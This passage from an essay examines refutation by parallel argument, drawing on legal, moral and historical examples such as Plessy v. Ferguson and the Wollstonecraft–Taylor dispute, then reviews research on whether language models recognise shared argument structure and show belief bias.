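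Lawyers argue this way too. In *Arguments, Meta-arguments, and Metadialogues*, Finocchiaro repeats an example that the logician Irving Copi took from a 1952 opinion of the US Supreme Court. Some people had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not cover films, because companies make and show them for profit. Justice Clark answered that publishers also sell books, newspapers and magazines for profit, yet the amendment protects them. His answer refutes the argument from profit, but it leaves open whether films differ from books in some other way, such as their effect on an audience.

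The method is riskier when the strength of an argument depends on facts about its subject. Davies compares two of Aristotle's examples of a fallacy:

- This is yellow; if it is honey, it is yellow; so it is honey.
- The ground is wet; when it has rained, the ground is wet; so it has rained.

Both arguments are invalid. But someone who sees water in the courtyard and the street has good reason to think it has rained, because few other things would wet them both, while many things are yellow. A critic who used the honey argument to dismiss the rain argument would be wrongly rejecting a good argument. The rain argument is good partly because there are few other likely explanations, so the number of such explanations belongs to the core, although neither argument mentions it.

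### Matching the parts

Juthe tries to define more exactly what a parallel has to preserve. He lists the parts, or "elements", of each argument and asks whether they correspond one to one. A part of the parallel is the counterpart of a part of the target if each relates in the same way to the other parts of its own argument. The parts themselves can be as different as toddlers and teenagers. Only the parts that determine whether the argument gives a good reason for its conclusion need counterparts.

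One of his examples is an exchange about abortion. Harry Gensler used a principle of consistency to argue that abortion is impermissible, and Bryan Wilson answered with a parallel argument about contraception.

| Part | Gensler's argument | Wilson's parallel |
|---|---|---|
| What consistency requires | If you are consistent and think abortion normally permissible, you consent to the idea of your having been aborted in normal circumstances. | If you are consistent and think contraception normally permissible, you consent to the idea of your conception having been prevented. |
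| Your attitude | You do not consent to that idea. | You do not consent to that idea. |
| Conclusion | So if you are consistent, you do not think abortion normally permissible. | So if you are consistent, you do not think contraception normally permissible. |

Most people would reject Wilson's conclusion. To show that the two arguments differ, a defender of Gensler must find something that supports the abortion argument and has no counterpart in the table's other column. One candidate is that abortion happens to something that already exists, whereas contraception prevents something from ever existing. Perhaps consistency requires us to imagine ourselves only in the place of beings that exist. The defender would then have a reason to accept Gensler's premise about consistency and reject Wilson's, but would also have to argue that a fetus is the kind of being whose place we should imagine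 ourselves in.

Juthe argues that corresponding in this way is not the same as sharing a logical form, so a parallel argument is not simply a counterexample to a form. His main evidence is an argument for the existence of God, or something like a god, that the philosopher Henry Sidgwick stated but did not endorse. Its first premise is that the action I have most reason to take is always the one that will make me happiest in the long run. The second is that this action is also always the one that morality requires. The third is that if the universe has no moral government, the happiest course is not always the moral one. The argument concludes that the universe has a moral government.

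J. L. Mackie replied with a story about a general. If the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, the army will be wiped out unless it withdraws. The general must not let the army be wiped out, but must not withdraw either, because that would let down the allies. The general concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength. Sidgwick's argument is valid and the general's is not, so they cannot have the same form in every relevant detail. But the reply is effective, because both arguments infer the facts from what it would be reasonable to do.

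This example supports Juthe's claim that a parallel can work without an exact match of form. His explanation is less convincing. He says that the general's story reveals a false unstated premise that Sidgwick's argument needs to be valid. But Sidgwick's argument is valid as it stands, so if its conclusion is false, one of its stated premises must be false. A better explanation is that Mackie attacked the grounds for the premises. If we do not know whether the universe has a moral government, we have no right to be sure that self-interest and morality always recommend the same action. Similarly, until the general knows where the enemy is, he has no right to be sure that he can both save the army and stand by the allies.

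Juthe also presents Govier as holding that parallel arguments work by sharing a logical form, which seems unfair because she denies that the connection has to be formal in the usual narrow sense. Juthe does disagree with Bruce Waller, who thinks that people who dispute whether two cases match can settle it only by stating the general principle behind one case and asking whether it covers the other. Juthe answers that people usually compare cases directly. In Hume's *Dialogues*, Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine and so probably had a designer. Philo replies that it also resembles a plant, and so probably grew from a seed. Neither needs a principle about which resemblances count, and any principle they stated would be as controversial as the conclusion. But as Juthe acknowledges, comparing cases requires the same kind of judgement about relevance as formulating a principle,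 so neither method gives an automatic test of sameness.

### An argument about two arguments

Finocchiaro shows where this judgement enters by writing out the critic's reasoning, which he calls a meta-argument, an argument about other arguments. The critic reasons that the parallel has a certain flaw, that the target corresponds to the parallel in structure and content, and that the target therefore has the same flaw. This is an argument from analogy, and one can assess it like any other by asking how many similarities and differences there are and how much they matter.

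This reply answers Oliver's objection to the method. Oliver took "these arguments have the same form" to mean that there is some form they both have, which is true of any two arguments. Finocchiaro treats sameness of form as a relation between two whole arguments. He compares it to Quine's view that two words can have the same meaning without meanings existing as objects. In his earlier paper, Finocchiaro offered a stricter definition, that two arguments have the same form only if every form of one is also a form of the other. By that definition, the arguments about Reagan and about red things differ in form, because only the one about red things moves from "everything" to "something". But he thought this definition was still too formal, and preferred to compare the arguments by analogy.

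John Woods and Brent Hudak instead treat the critic's reasoning as deductively valid. On their account, if two arguments share the deep structure that determines whether an argument is good, then either both are good or both are bad. So if the critic knows that the arguments share this structure and that one is bad, the other must be bad too. But the critic is no surer of the shared structure than Finocchiaro's critic is of the analogy.

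### Whether the method refutes itself

Davies argues that refutation by parallel argument fails by its own standard. The reasoning runs as follows.

1. An argument with true premises and a false conclusion is invalid.
2. To get from the parallel to the target, the critic needs a general rule: some argument of a given form is invalid, therefore every argument of that form is invalid.
3. "Some Englishman is a drunkard, therefore every Englishman is a drunkard" has a true premise and a false conclusion, so it is invalid.
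4. Its form is "some, therefore every".
5. By the general rule, every argument of the form "some, therefore every" is invalid.
6. The general rule itself has that form, so it is invalid, and the critic cannot use it.

Davies can consistently use the method he rejects, because he can assume for the sake of argument that it works and show that this leads to its failure. This is an ordinary reductio. The definition of invalidity and the verdict on the argument about Englishmen are also correct. The doubtful premises are the general rule and the claim that it has the same form as that argument.

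Oliver's argument about red things is enough by itself to show that the general rule is false. Davies quotes four logic textbooks that describe the method, one of which asks for an argument with "exactly the same form". If that means only that the two arguments fit the same formula, his objection succeeds. But a critic only needs to claim that this target matches this parallel in everything that affects whether the premises support the conclusion, which does not require a rule about every argument that fits a formula. The general rule is true by definition if we restrict it to arguments that match to that extent.

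The restricted rule still moves from "some" to "every", but so do many good arguments. If some copy of a printing has a misprint on page 12, we can reasonably infer that every copy has it, because copies of one printing are alike in such ways. Likewise, arguments that match in everything relevant to their validity must be either all valid or all invalid. Davies's parallel differs from the restricted rule in a relevant way, because Englishmen are not all alike in how much they drink.

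Davies also restates the general rule as an if-then sentence and argues that, if it were true, it would be false of itself. This doesn't follow, because an if-then sentence can be true when the corresponding inference is invalid. For example, it is true that if Moby Dick is a whale, he breathes air, but the inference "Moby Dick is a whale, so he breathes air" is not valid without the premise that whales breathe air. So even if every inference from "some" to "every" were invalid, an if-then sentence containing those words could still be true.

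### A challenge instead of a proof

Davies still thinks it "perfectly proper" to tell someone "you might as well argue" something absurd, as long as nobody takes this for a proof of invalidity. Suppose someone argues that a wall is red and therefore not green, and a critic replies that one might as well argue that it is red and therefore not crumbling. The defender can answer that nothing can be red and green all over, whereas many things are both red and crumbling. This answer saves the original argument by stating a premise it relied on.

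Used this way, a parallel shifts the burden of proof. The critic must first make a reasonable case that the parts correspond and that the premises have equal support. The defender then has to name a difference and explain why it affects the step from premises to conclusion. A defender who can't do this but still accepts only one of the arguments is judging two cases differently without a relevant difference between them. Juthe calls such a person "inconsequent", which is different from contradicting oneself.

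Krabbe describes a dialogue in which Wilma gives an argument and Bruce criticises it. If Bruce only asks why the conclusion follows, Wilma has to give more reasons, but if he charges her with a fallacy, he has to show that she committed one. She can then ask him why her argument is invalid, and he can answer with a parallel argument. Wilma has several ways to answer the charge. If she argued that it is raining and so we won't go out, she can add the premise that we never go out in the rain, which Bruce can then dispute. Or she can say she never meant the argument to be deductive, in which case she may have to weaken her conclusion to "we probably won't go out". Each of these answers commits her to something she had left unsaid.

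A parallel can also shift the burden in an argument's favour. In an example from van Laar's *Arguments from parallel reasoning* (2014), someone accepts cameras on satellites because they are cost-effective, despite the loss of privacy. An advocate of cameras on drones replies that the reasoning for drones is comparable. The first person must then accept drone cameras, reconsider satellite cameras or find a difference, such as that a drone can hover outside a bedroom window.

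A stubborn defender can abuse this arrangement, because any two things differ in some way. Juthe gives the example of a Swedish newspaper editorial about a plan to monitor internet use. Supporters of such plans often say that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear, and the editorial asked why, in that case, most of us lock the toilet door. A supporter could reply that using the toilet and using the internet are too different to compare. Juthe advises presenting the locked door as a counterexample to the principle that whoever has nothing to hide should not mind being watched. The supporter must then either deny relying on that principle or revise it, and can no longer just object to the comparison. Even this requires some cooperation from the supporter, since Krabbe concludes that a critic can pin an arguer down to a formal fallacy, "but only if she lets us".

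## Who decides that the parallel conclusion is absurd

Even when both sides agree that two arguments share their reasoning, the defender can still accept the parallel's conclusion. The National Rifle Association, the American gun owners' lobby, distributed a bumper sticker that read "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns." Opponents printed one that replaced "guns" with "gum." In *Understanding Arguments*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Fogelin (2010) explain that the parody's argument would have to be that we should not outlaw gum because it would be bad if only outlaws had it. The premise is false, but the parody would fail even if the premise were true, because the conclusion is sensible.

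The conclusion also has to be one that the arguer rejects. In the comments on Alexander's post at Slate Star Codex, a reader called Gilbert built a parallel with the supposedly absurd conclusion that rich men's power to coerce destitute women into sex is an argument against private property. Another reader answered that communists had been saying this for a couple of centuries. Gilbert conceded that the parallel would not work on a Marxist, but pointed out that few of the people it was aimed at were Marxists.

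### Three kinds of absurdity

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum* divides the results that can refute a claim into self-contradictions, falsehoods and implausibilities. For parallel arguments, a more useful question is who has grounds for rejecting the conclusion. Observation or proof shows some conclusions to be false, nearly everyone judges others to be false, and some are merely unwelcome to the critic.

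The test is strongest when observation or proof can rule out the parallel conclusion. Sinnott-Armstrong and Fogelin imagine someone arguing that a higher salary would let one person buy more things, so if everyone had a higher salary, everyone could buy more things. The reply is a parallel argument that if one person stands up at a ball game, that person gets a better view, so if everyone stands up, everyone gets a better view. Anyone who has been to a ball game knows that the conclusion is false. In mathematics, proof can rule out the conclusion. Suppose someone infers from *xa* = *xb* that *a* = *b*. If *x* is 0, *a* is 3 and *b* is 5, the premise is true because both sides equal 0, but the same inference leads to 3 = 5, which no defender can accept.

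Moral conclusions rarely allow this kind of check, but nearly everyone may still reject them. Alexander takes an example from *After Virtue*, where the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre reports, without endorsing it, the argument that because I cannot will that my mother had aborted me, I cannot consistently deny other people a right to life. Alexander imagines having been conceived when his mother raped his father. He could not will that a policeman had prevented the rape, but it would be absurd to conclude that the police have no right to prevent rapes. Most people are far surer that the police have this right than they are of any theory about what we can consistently will. The parallel is therefore strong evidence against the argument, though not proof, because near-universal moral judgements have sometimes been wrong.

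An unwelcome conclusion gives no reason to reject an argument unless something else counts against that conclusion. Sinnott-Armstrong and Fogelin recall that Bishop Wilberforce asked Thomas Huxley, who was defending evolution, whether he had descended from apes on his mother's side or his father's. The crowd laughed because they thought any answer would be absurd. Huxley could have said "both", and biologists now agree that our ancestors included apes. Wilberforce had usefully shown the audience what believing Huxley would commit them to, but he had not refuted anything. Many of them probably thought the conclusion was plainly false, so a critic cannot tell from laughter alone whether a conclusion is false or merely unwelcome.

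### Coppée on slavery and marriage

In his *Elements of Rhetoric* (1859), published two years before the American Civil War, Coppée used a parallel argument to answer an argument against slavery. In his example, a master beats a slave to death, and someone concludes that "a system which will allow it" is evil. Coppée replied that husbands had beaten wives to death and fathers had beaten children to death, so "by the same reasoning we should object to matrimony and paternity". He wrote that every human system has its evils, and that people who try to prove them with invalid arguments hurt their own cause.

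Hardly anyone, then or now, thinks that marriage and parenthood are evil in themselves, so Coppée's conclusion that they are was absurd enough. The weak point in the argument is the word "allow". If a system allows everything that sometimes happens within it, Coppée was right, because a killing under slavery condemns slavery no more than a killing in a marriage condemns marriage. But an opponent of slavery would more likely have meant that the system gave masters the power to do such things.

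In 1829 the Supreme Court of North Carolina, a slave state, had already explained why that power was different. It was hearing the case of John Mann, who had shot and wounded Lydia, an enslaved woman he had hired, as she ran from a beating. Lawyers had compared the master's authority with that of a parent over a child or a tutor over a pupil, according to the text of the opinion at the Caselaw Access Project. Judge Thomas Ruffin rejected the comparison. "There is no likeness between the cases," he wrote, in a passage that Harriet Beecher Stowe quoted in *What Is Slavery*, a chapter of her *Key to Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1853). According to *State v. Mann*, an article from the historians' society AAIHS, he reasoned that the purpose of slavery was the master's profit and security and the public safety, and that since nobody would willingly submit to it, only "uncontrolled authority over the body"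 could secure obedience.

Ruffin later limited that authority. Kodama notes in *19世紀前半のノースカロライナ州に見る奴隷所有者の権利*, a study of slaveholders' rights in North Carolina, that ten years later he held that masters must not kill their slaves. So by 1859 an abolitionist could not have said that the state's law permitted the killing in Coppée's example. But slavery still depended on violence to make people work, and deaths were a predictable result, whereas marriage doesn't depend on violence. Gilbert draws the same distinction in the comments at Slate Star Codex, where he argues that treating people as objects is the point of slavery but an abuse of marriage. Another commenter suggests that the difference is that a wife can leave and a slave could not. That is a less convincing answer to Coppée, because a small child cannot leave a violent father, and in 1859 many wives could not get a divorce.

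The argument about power applies to marriage to some extent. In 1848 the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls had complained that the law let husbands chastise their wives. Someone who agreed could have told Coppée that giving one person power over another's body was wrong in marriage too, and that the remedy was to change marriage law. This conclusion is much milder than "marriage is evil", and it turned out to be right. Coppée's charge would have sounded decisive to readers who saw nothing wrong with marriage as it was. They could reject the extreme conclusion without asking whether slavery was different or marriage law needed reform.

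### Accepting the odd conclusion

In 1792 Thomas Taylor, a translator of Plato, anonymously published *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes* to mock Mary Wollstonecraft, who had just published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. Yücel (2024), in *The Place of Animals in Wollstonecraft's Early Educational Writings*, summarises the satire as arguing that if all men have equal rights then so do women, and if women do then so do animals, and even vegetables and minerals. Taylor thought this reduced Wollstonecraft's position to absurdity. In 1974 the philosopher Peter Singer accepted the extension to animals that Taylor had found absurd, arguing in *All Animals Are Equal* that the principle behind women's equality applies to them too.

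Animal Ethics (2008), a philosophy blog, reduces the dispute to three claims that cannot all be true. Rejecting any one of them removes the inconsistency.

| | Women have rights | Animals do not have rights | If women have rights, animals have rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Singer | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Someone who bases rights on reason | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

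Logic limits how confident we can be in the three claims together, but it does not determine which one to give up. At most two of them can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. If someone is 99 percent sure that women have rights and 90 percent sure that animals have rights if women do, they can be at most 11 percent sure that animals have no rights, because 2 − 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.11. Someone who, like Taylor, began 99 percent sure that animals have no rights, and who was also 90 percent sure of the conditional claim, could be at most 11 percent sure that women have rights.

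The last row of the table is closest to what Wollstonecraft wrote. She asked what raises human beings above the "brute creation" and answered, "in Reason". She argued that women should have the same rights as men because they can reason as men can, and she did not think animals could. Taylor's parallel therefore lacked equal support, and it failed against her whether or not animals have rights. Her answer is still open to the objection that newborn babies cannot reason either. She could reply, as Yücel's account suggests, that God created all human beings with the capacity for reason, but that will not persuade readers who do not share her theology.

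Singer avoids the difficulty by basing his argument on the capacity to suffer, which babies and many animals have. He also accepts only part of Taylor's satirical conclusion. His principle is that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, which "may lead to different treatment and different rights". A dog, for example, has an interest in avoiding pain but no use for a vote. The principle doesn't extend to vegetables and minerals because, as far as we know, they cannot suffer.

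Wollstonecraft herself did not think concern for animals was absurd. In *Original Stories*, her earlier book for children, a girl says there is no harm in killing insects that disgust her. Her governess defends the insects with a parallel argument. She points out that she is stronger than the girl, who is often troublesome, and yet does not kill her.

A defender can reasonably accept an odd conclusion when there is evidence for it apart from the argument and people's reasons for rejecting it are weak. Animals' nervous systems and behaviour are evidence that they suffer, whatever one thinks about the rights of women. People who eat animals or make them work also have a motive not to look closely at that evidence. But nothing supports the conclusion that everyone at a ball game sees better when everyone stands, so a defender who accepted it would be doing so only to protect the argument.

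The defender also has to be sincere. Sinnott-Armstrong and Fogelin describe a member of the British Parliament who defended the death penalty on the grounds that life in prison was much more cruel. Someone replied that in that case murderers should get life in prison, and people guilty of lesser crimes should get death. The member could have accepted this and proposed it as a law, denied that the worst crime should get the worst punishment, or called for abolishing life imprisonment. He was unwilling to do any of these, which suggests that he did not believe his own argument.

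### Three questions about a railway car

Sinnott-Armstrong and Fogelin put three questions to any reductio:

1. Is the result really absurd?
2. Does the claim really imply it?
3. Could a minor change to the claim avoid it?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the reductio fails. If the answer to the third is yes, they call the reductio "shallow". For example, the claim that Tiger Woods is better than any golfer in history implies that he is better than himself, but a fan can fix it by adding the word "other". A deep reductio forces the defender to change something essential or give up the claim.

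The same questions apply to a parallel argument in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law requiring separate railway cars for black and white passengers. The law's opponents argued that the reasoning used to defend it would also let a state require separate cars for people with a certain hair colour, or make white people paint their houses white and black people paint theirs black.

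Both sides judged these laws absurd, although no observation or proof could show that they were. The Court did not defend them. It replied that every exercise of the police power, a state's general power to make laws for public order and welfare, "must be reasonable", according to Teaching American History's text of *Plessy v. Ferguson*.

Whether the absurd laws follow depends on what was supposed to justify the railway law. They follow if a state may separate people whenever it gives each group something equally good, because one colour of house is as good as another and one side of the street is as good as the other. The Court replied that the state may make only reasonable separations, which amounts to trying the minor change in the third question.

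In the passage quoted in the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion on the Plessy v. Ferguson Case*, the Court said that a legislature deciding what was reasonable could consider "the established usages, customs and traditions of the people", along with their comfort and public order. Separating people by race was an established custom in Louisiana and separating them by hair colour was not, so this standard distinguishes the two laws. But the case was about whether the state could enforce that custom. By the same standard, a town that had long made black and white residents paint their houses different colours could have called that reasonable too. The parallel was therefore closer than the Court allowed. Justice Harlan was the only dissenter, FindLaw notes, and the doctrine of "separate but equal" survived until *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

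### When a repair is legitimate

Other repairs are good. A commenter at Slate Star Codex imagines a father who tells his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She answers that Martin Luther King was a criminal too, and would not have been a bad influence. Others suggest that the father could say which crimes he means. King broke unjust laws to protest against them, while the boyfriend might, for example, rob liquor stores. This repair is legitimate because a person's reasons for breaking the law affect what sort of influence they are, whether or not anyone mentions King.

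A rule's purpose can also justify repairing it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Fogelin imagine a city that requires zoos to keep all mammals in clean, dry cages, until one zoo acquires a whale. The city wanted healthy animals and a dry cage would kill a whale, so an exception for whales is not a trick to save the rule. The same purpose would justify exceptions for other mammals that need water, including ones nobody had thought of.

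Some repairs require new evidence. The About.com glossary entry *reductio ad absurdum* quotes the rhetorician Adams Sherman Hill, who in 1895 considered the argument that people should give up football because players sometimes get badly hurt. Hill answered that riders and boatmen also face danger. A critic of football could reply that football injures people much more often. This repair is not ad hoc, because the frequency of injuries obviously matters, but the original argument relied only on injuries happening "sometimes". The critic now has to produce figures, and if they show that riding is more dangerous, has to conclude that people should give up riding too.

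An ad hoc repair, by contrast, excludes the embarrassing case without giving a reason that would apply to anything else. One test is whether the defender will follow the new rule elsewhere. Another bumper sticker aimed at the National Rifle Association read "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will shoot their children by mistake." It would be good if nobody else did so, and by reasoning like the Association's, guns should be outlawed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Fogelin suggest replying that bad effects are enough to show that a law should not pass, but good effects are not enough to show that it should, because the law might still violate someone's rights. That is a serious distinction, and it applies to far more than guns. An Association member who relies on it here but supports banning some drug merely because the ban would do good has not given a reason for treating guns differently.

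## Whether language models recognise a shared structure

A parallel argument helps only readers who can see that it has the same structure as the target argument. Govier thought people usually see this before they put the arguments into symbols. No published study seems to have given language models target arguments with absurd parallels and asked whether the fault in each parallel is also in its target. The closest existing test is the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools.

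### Parallel questions in the law-school test

Some multiple-choice questions on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) present a short argument and ask which of five others has the same pattern of reasoning or the same flaw. Here is a made-up example.

> Every member of the rowing team gets up before six. None of the chess players is on the rowing team. So none of the chess players gets up before six. Which argument has the same flaw?

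- (A) Every member of the rowing team eats breakfast at school. None of the chess players eats breakfast at school. So none of the chess players is on the rowing team.
- (B) Every bus to the harbour stops at the market. The number 9 bus stops at the market. So the number 9 bus goes to the harbour.
- (C) Every oak in the park loses its leaves in winter. None of the maples in the park is an oak. So none of the maples in the park loses its leaves in winter.
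- (D) Most loaves from the bakery contain rye. This loaf is from the bakery. So this loaf contains rye.
- (E) Every novel on the shelf is in French. None of the French books is for sale. So none of the novels on the shelf is for sale.

The argument about chess players treats "every rower gets up before six" as if it meant that only rowers do. Its form is "All A are B; no C is A; so no C is B." The answer is (C), which likewise assumes that only oaks lose their leaves. Since maples lose theirs too, (C) would also refute the argument about chess players. Someone who matched topics or wording would probably choose (A) or (E), because (A) has the same subject and both repeat the sequence "every, none, so none", but both are valid. Options (B) and (D) have different flaws, since (B) overlooks other buses that stop at the market and (D) treats "most" as "all".

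These questions were relatively hard for computers in 2021. *From LSAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that picks out phrases in the text and the "if … then" relations between them. It uses two laws of logic to derive further relations, turning "if P, then Q" into "if not Q, then not P" and combining "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then R" into "if P, then R". It then puts the results into ordinary words for a language model, which chooses an answer. The system got 63.5 percent of 510 logical-reasoning questions right, compared with 57.8 percent for the language model alone and 20 percent for guessing. It scored almost 60 percent both on questions that ask for a matching flaw and on questions about what would weaken an argument, and above 70 percent on the other types, about fifteen in all.

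These figures can all describe the same set of questions only if the two hard types made up at least 65 percent of it. The breakdown may come from ReClor, a similar collection on which the system scored 70.7 percent overall. Either way, the low score on matching flaws is plausible because of how the system worked. Applying correct laws of logic yields only what follows from the premises, but the flaw in the rowing argument is a step that does not follow. The system therefore had no record of the step it needed to find in another argument.

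Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer have since come close to a perfect score. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on ten earlier exams with a total of 633 logical-reasoning questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99.1 percent right, and Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking got about 98 percent. Ku also used a 77-question test from April 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. Kimi K2 Thinking answered every question correctly when the prompt contained little more than the question. DeepSeek-R1 did so with two other prompts, one that cast it as an expert instructor and one that let it reply only with a letter.

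The perfect scores do not show that these two models are better than the others. A model that gets 97.5 percent of questions right has about one chance in seven of getting 77 in a row, and Kimi K2 Thinking made one and three mistakes with the other two prompts. The older tests measure ability better because they have many more questions. The models might have memorised some of those questions, but they scored about as high on the new test.

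Ku reports separate scores only for logical reasoning and reading comprehension, not for parallel questions, but the overall score limits how badly the models can have done on them. GPT-5 missed about six of the 633 questions. If, for illustration, 40 of the 633 were parallel questions and all six mistakes were among them, GPT-5 would still have got 85 percent of the parallel questions right. Models released since then are stronger, so it would be surprising if they still got many ordinary questions of this kind wrong.

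The written reasoning contributes to these scores. When Ku switched it off, GPT-5's mistakes on the 633 questions rose from about 6 to about 30, and Claude Opus 4's from about 13 to about 38. But two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also reasoned at length and got only 54 and 57 percent right. On all 1,037 questions from the older tests, GPT-5 made 28 mistakes when it answered once and 10 when Ku took the most common of five answers. Ku calls this gain negligible because it is only 1.7 percentage points, but it removed nearly two thirds of the mistakes.

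### What multiple choice leaves untested

In an examination, one of the five options always matches, so a solver can find it by ruling out the other four or choosing the closest, without being able to judge whether a single parallel is close enough. A reader of Heidelberger's argument about water needs that ability, because the only argument to compare it with is Podhoretz's. To test whether a model has the ability, researchers would have to show the model pairs one at a time, including many that do not match, and count how often it accepts a bad match and how often it misses a good one.

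Examiners also write wrong options that are clearly wrong once a candidate has thought them through. An opponent in a debate has a motive to write something like (E), which sounds right but isn't, and then defend it. The LSAT results are weak evidence of how a model would cope with a persuasive case for a false match.

The question does not test the equal support condition, because a candidate can take every premise in the example for granted and consider only what follows. A model could correctly report that the arguments about infinite shrimp and infinite electrons have the same form and still be unable to determine whether one counts against the other.

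A right answer can also rest on bad reasoning. Ku had a small model's reasoning graded against the official explanations, with points for judging each option correctly and for giving the right reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reasoning averaged 0.89 when the final answer was correct and 0.47 when it was wrong. Most correct answers were therefore not lucky guesses, although some of the reasoning behind them was faulty. The examination also supplies the parallel argument, which a critic would have to invent.

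### Stories with the same moral

Good parallels often differ greatly from their targets in subject, as Leach's thirteen-year-old does from the toddlers. Research on analogy tests whether models can recognise a shared structure despite such differences. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories that each illustrate a proverb. In one, someone who wept over the struggles of starting a business has no regrets, because the most precious gold goes through the hottest furnace. In another, a young presenter named Lily becomes stronger with every obstacle and earns her village's respect. The model has to rate Lily's story as closer to the first than stories that illustrate other proverbs, even though some of those stories resemble the first on the surface.

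Given one story that matched and one that did not, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rated the matching story higher about 89 percent of the time. Two small models from Meta's Llama family scored 49 and 45 percent, no better than chance. Some of the better models' errors may be due to the task, since a story can fit more than one proverb. Judging parallel arguments requires more precision than this task, because two stories can share a moral even when almost everything that happens in them is different.

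On the stories, McGovern and colleagues found no evidence that the Llama models recognise more parallels than their answers show, although the study's title suggests that models do. They trained probes, small programs that try to predict the right answer from the numbers inside a model as it processes the text. If a probe succeeds where the model answers wrongly, the model may contain information that it does not use. The models and their probes both scored about 0.35 for mean average precision, a measure that reaches 1 when every matching story ranks above all the others.

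The gap appeared only with rhetorical parallels, which are passages in Augustine's Latin sermons that repeat a pattern, such as "strength might be weakened, health might be wounded". The probes scored 0.93 on these, while the Llama models' answers scored less than 0.18. However, parallel passages in a sermon are usually close together, and a program given only the distance between passages scored 0.98. The models had to answer without this clue because the researchers had shuffled the passages. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that distance dominates the result. The probes may have detected little more than each passage's position, so this is weak evidence that a model can recognise a parallel even when its answers don't show it.

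### Belief bias

In a refutation by parallel argument, one conclusion is usually believable and the other absurd, which makes it harder to see that the reasoning is the same. Psychologists have studied this difficulty for decades. In a classic 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to judge arguments that were valid or invalid and had believable or unbelievable conclusions. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives an example of each of the four combinations.

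| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers. | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects. |

Someone who considered only the logic would accept both arguments in the top row and reject both in the bottom row. But people often accept an invalid argument like the one about roses because its conclusion is true, and reject a valid one like the one about whales because its conclusion is false. This tendency is called belief bias, though researchers who study it in language models often call it the "content effect".

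Each row also contains a possible target and a possible parallel. In the bottom row, the argument about mice has true premises, a false conclusion and the same form as the argument about roses, so it shows that the argument about roses is invalid. In the top row, the argument about whales has a false premise, as the earlier parallel about sharks did, so using it against the argument about robins would raise a false alarm.

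A judge with belief bias may get both pairs wrong. The judge rejects the argument about mice but accepts the one about roses, without noticing that the reasoning is the same. The judge also wrongly thinks the argument about whales is invalid, so pointing out that the argument about robins has the same form seems to refute a good argument.

### How strong the bias is in language models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) give the clearest measurements in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They built 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises that relate three categories) from ten sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the conclusions were true, and the rest were false. They tested ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table gives the percentage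 of correct verdicts for two of these models, when they answered at once and when they first reasoned step by step.

| Kind of argument | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
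| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, a false conclusion lowered its accuracy on valid arguments by 39.1 points, and a true conclusion lowered its accuracy on invalid arguments by 30.5 points. The content effect is the average of these two drops, 34.8 points. It would be 0 if the truth of the conclusion made no difference and 100 if it alone determined the model's answers. The measure compares valid and invalid arguments separately, so a model doesn't appear biased merely because it calls too many arguments invalid.

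The study by Poddar and colleagues does not separate belief bias from a tendency to call arguments invalid. They gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and compared accuracy where validity and believability agree with accuracy where they conflict. Twelve models did better where the two agree, and the average difference was 10.8 points. But a quarter of the arguments were nonsense versions of ordinary ones, with words like "blargs" and "zimons", and another quarter were nonsense versions with the premises in reverse order. The researchers counted all the nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the agreeing group were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the conflicting group. A program that called every argument invalid would therefore score 78 percent on the agreeing group and 26 percent on the conflicting one, and would appear to have a belief bias of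 52 points even though it ignored the conclusions.

Something like this happened with Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest apparent bias, 46.9 points. It accepted only 16 percent of the valid arguments. Even if believability had not affected its accuracy on either valid or invalid arguments, the difference would still have been about 43 points. The two models that seemed to have the opposite of belief bias, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct, were too ready to accept arguments. The average of 10.8 points is therefore not a reliable estimate of belief bias.

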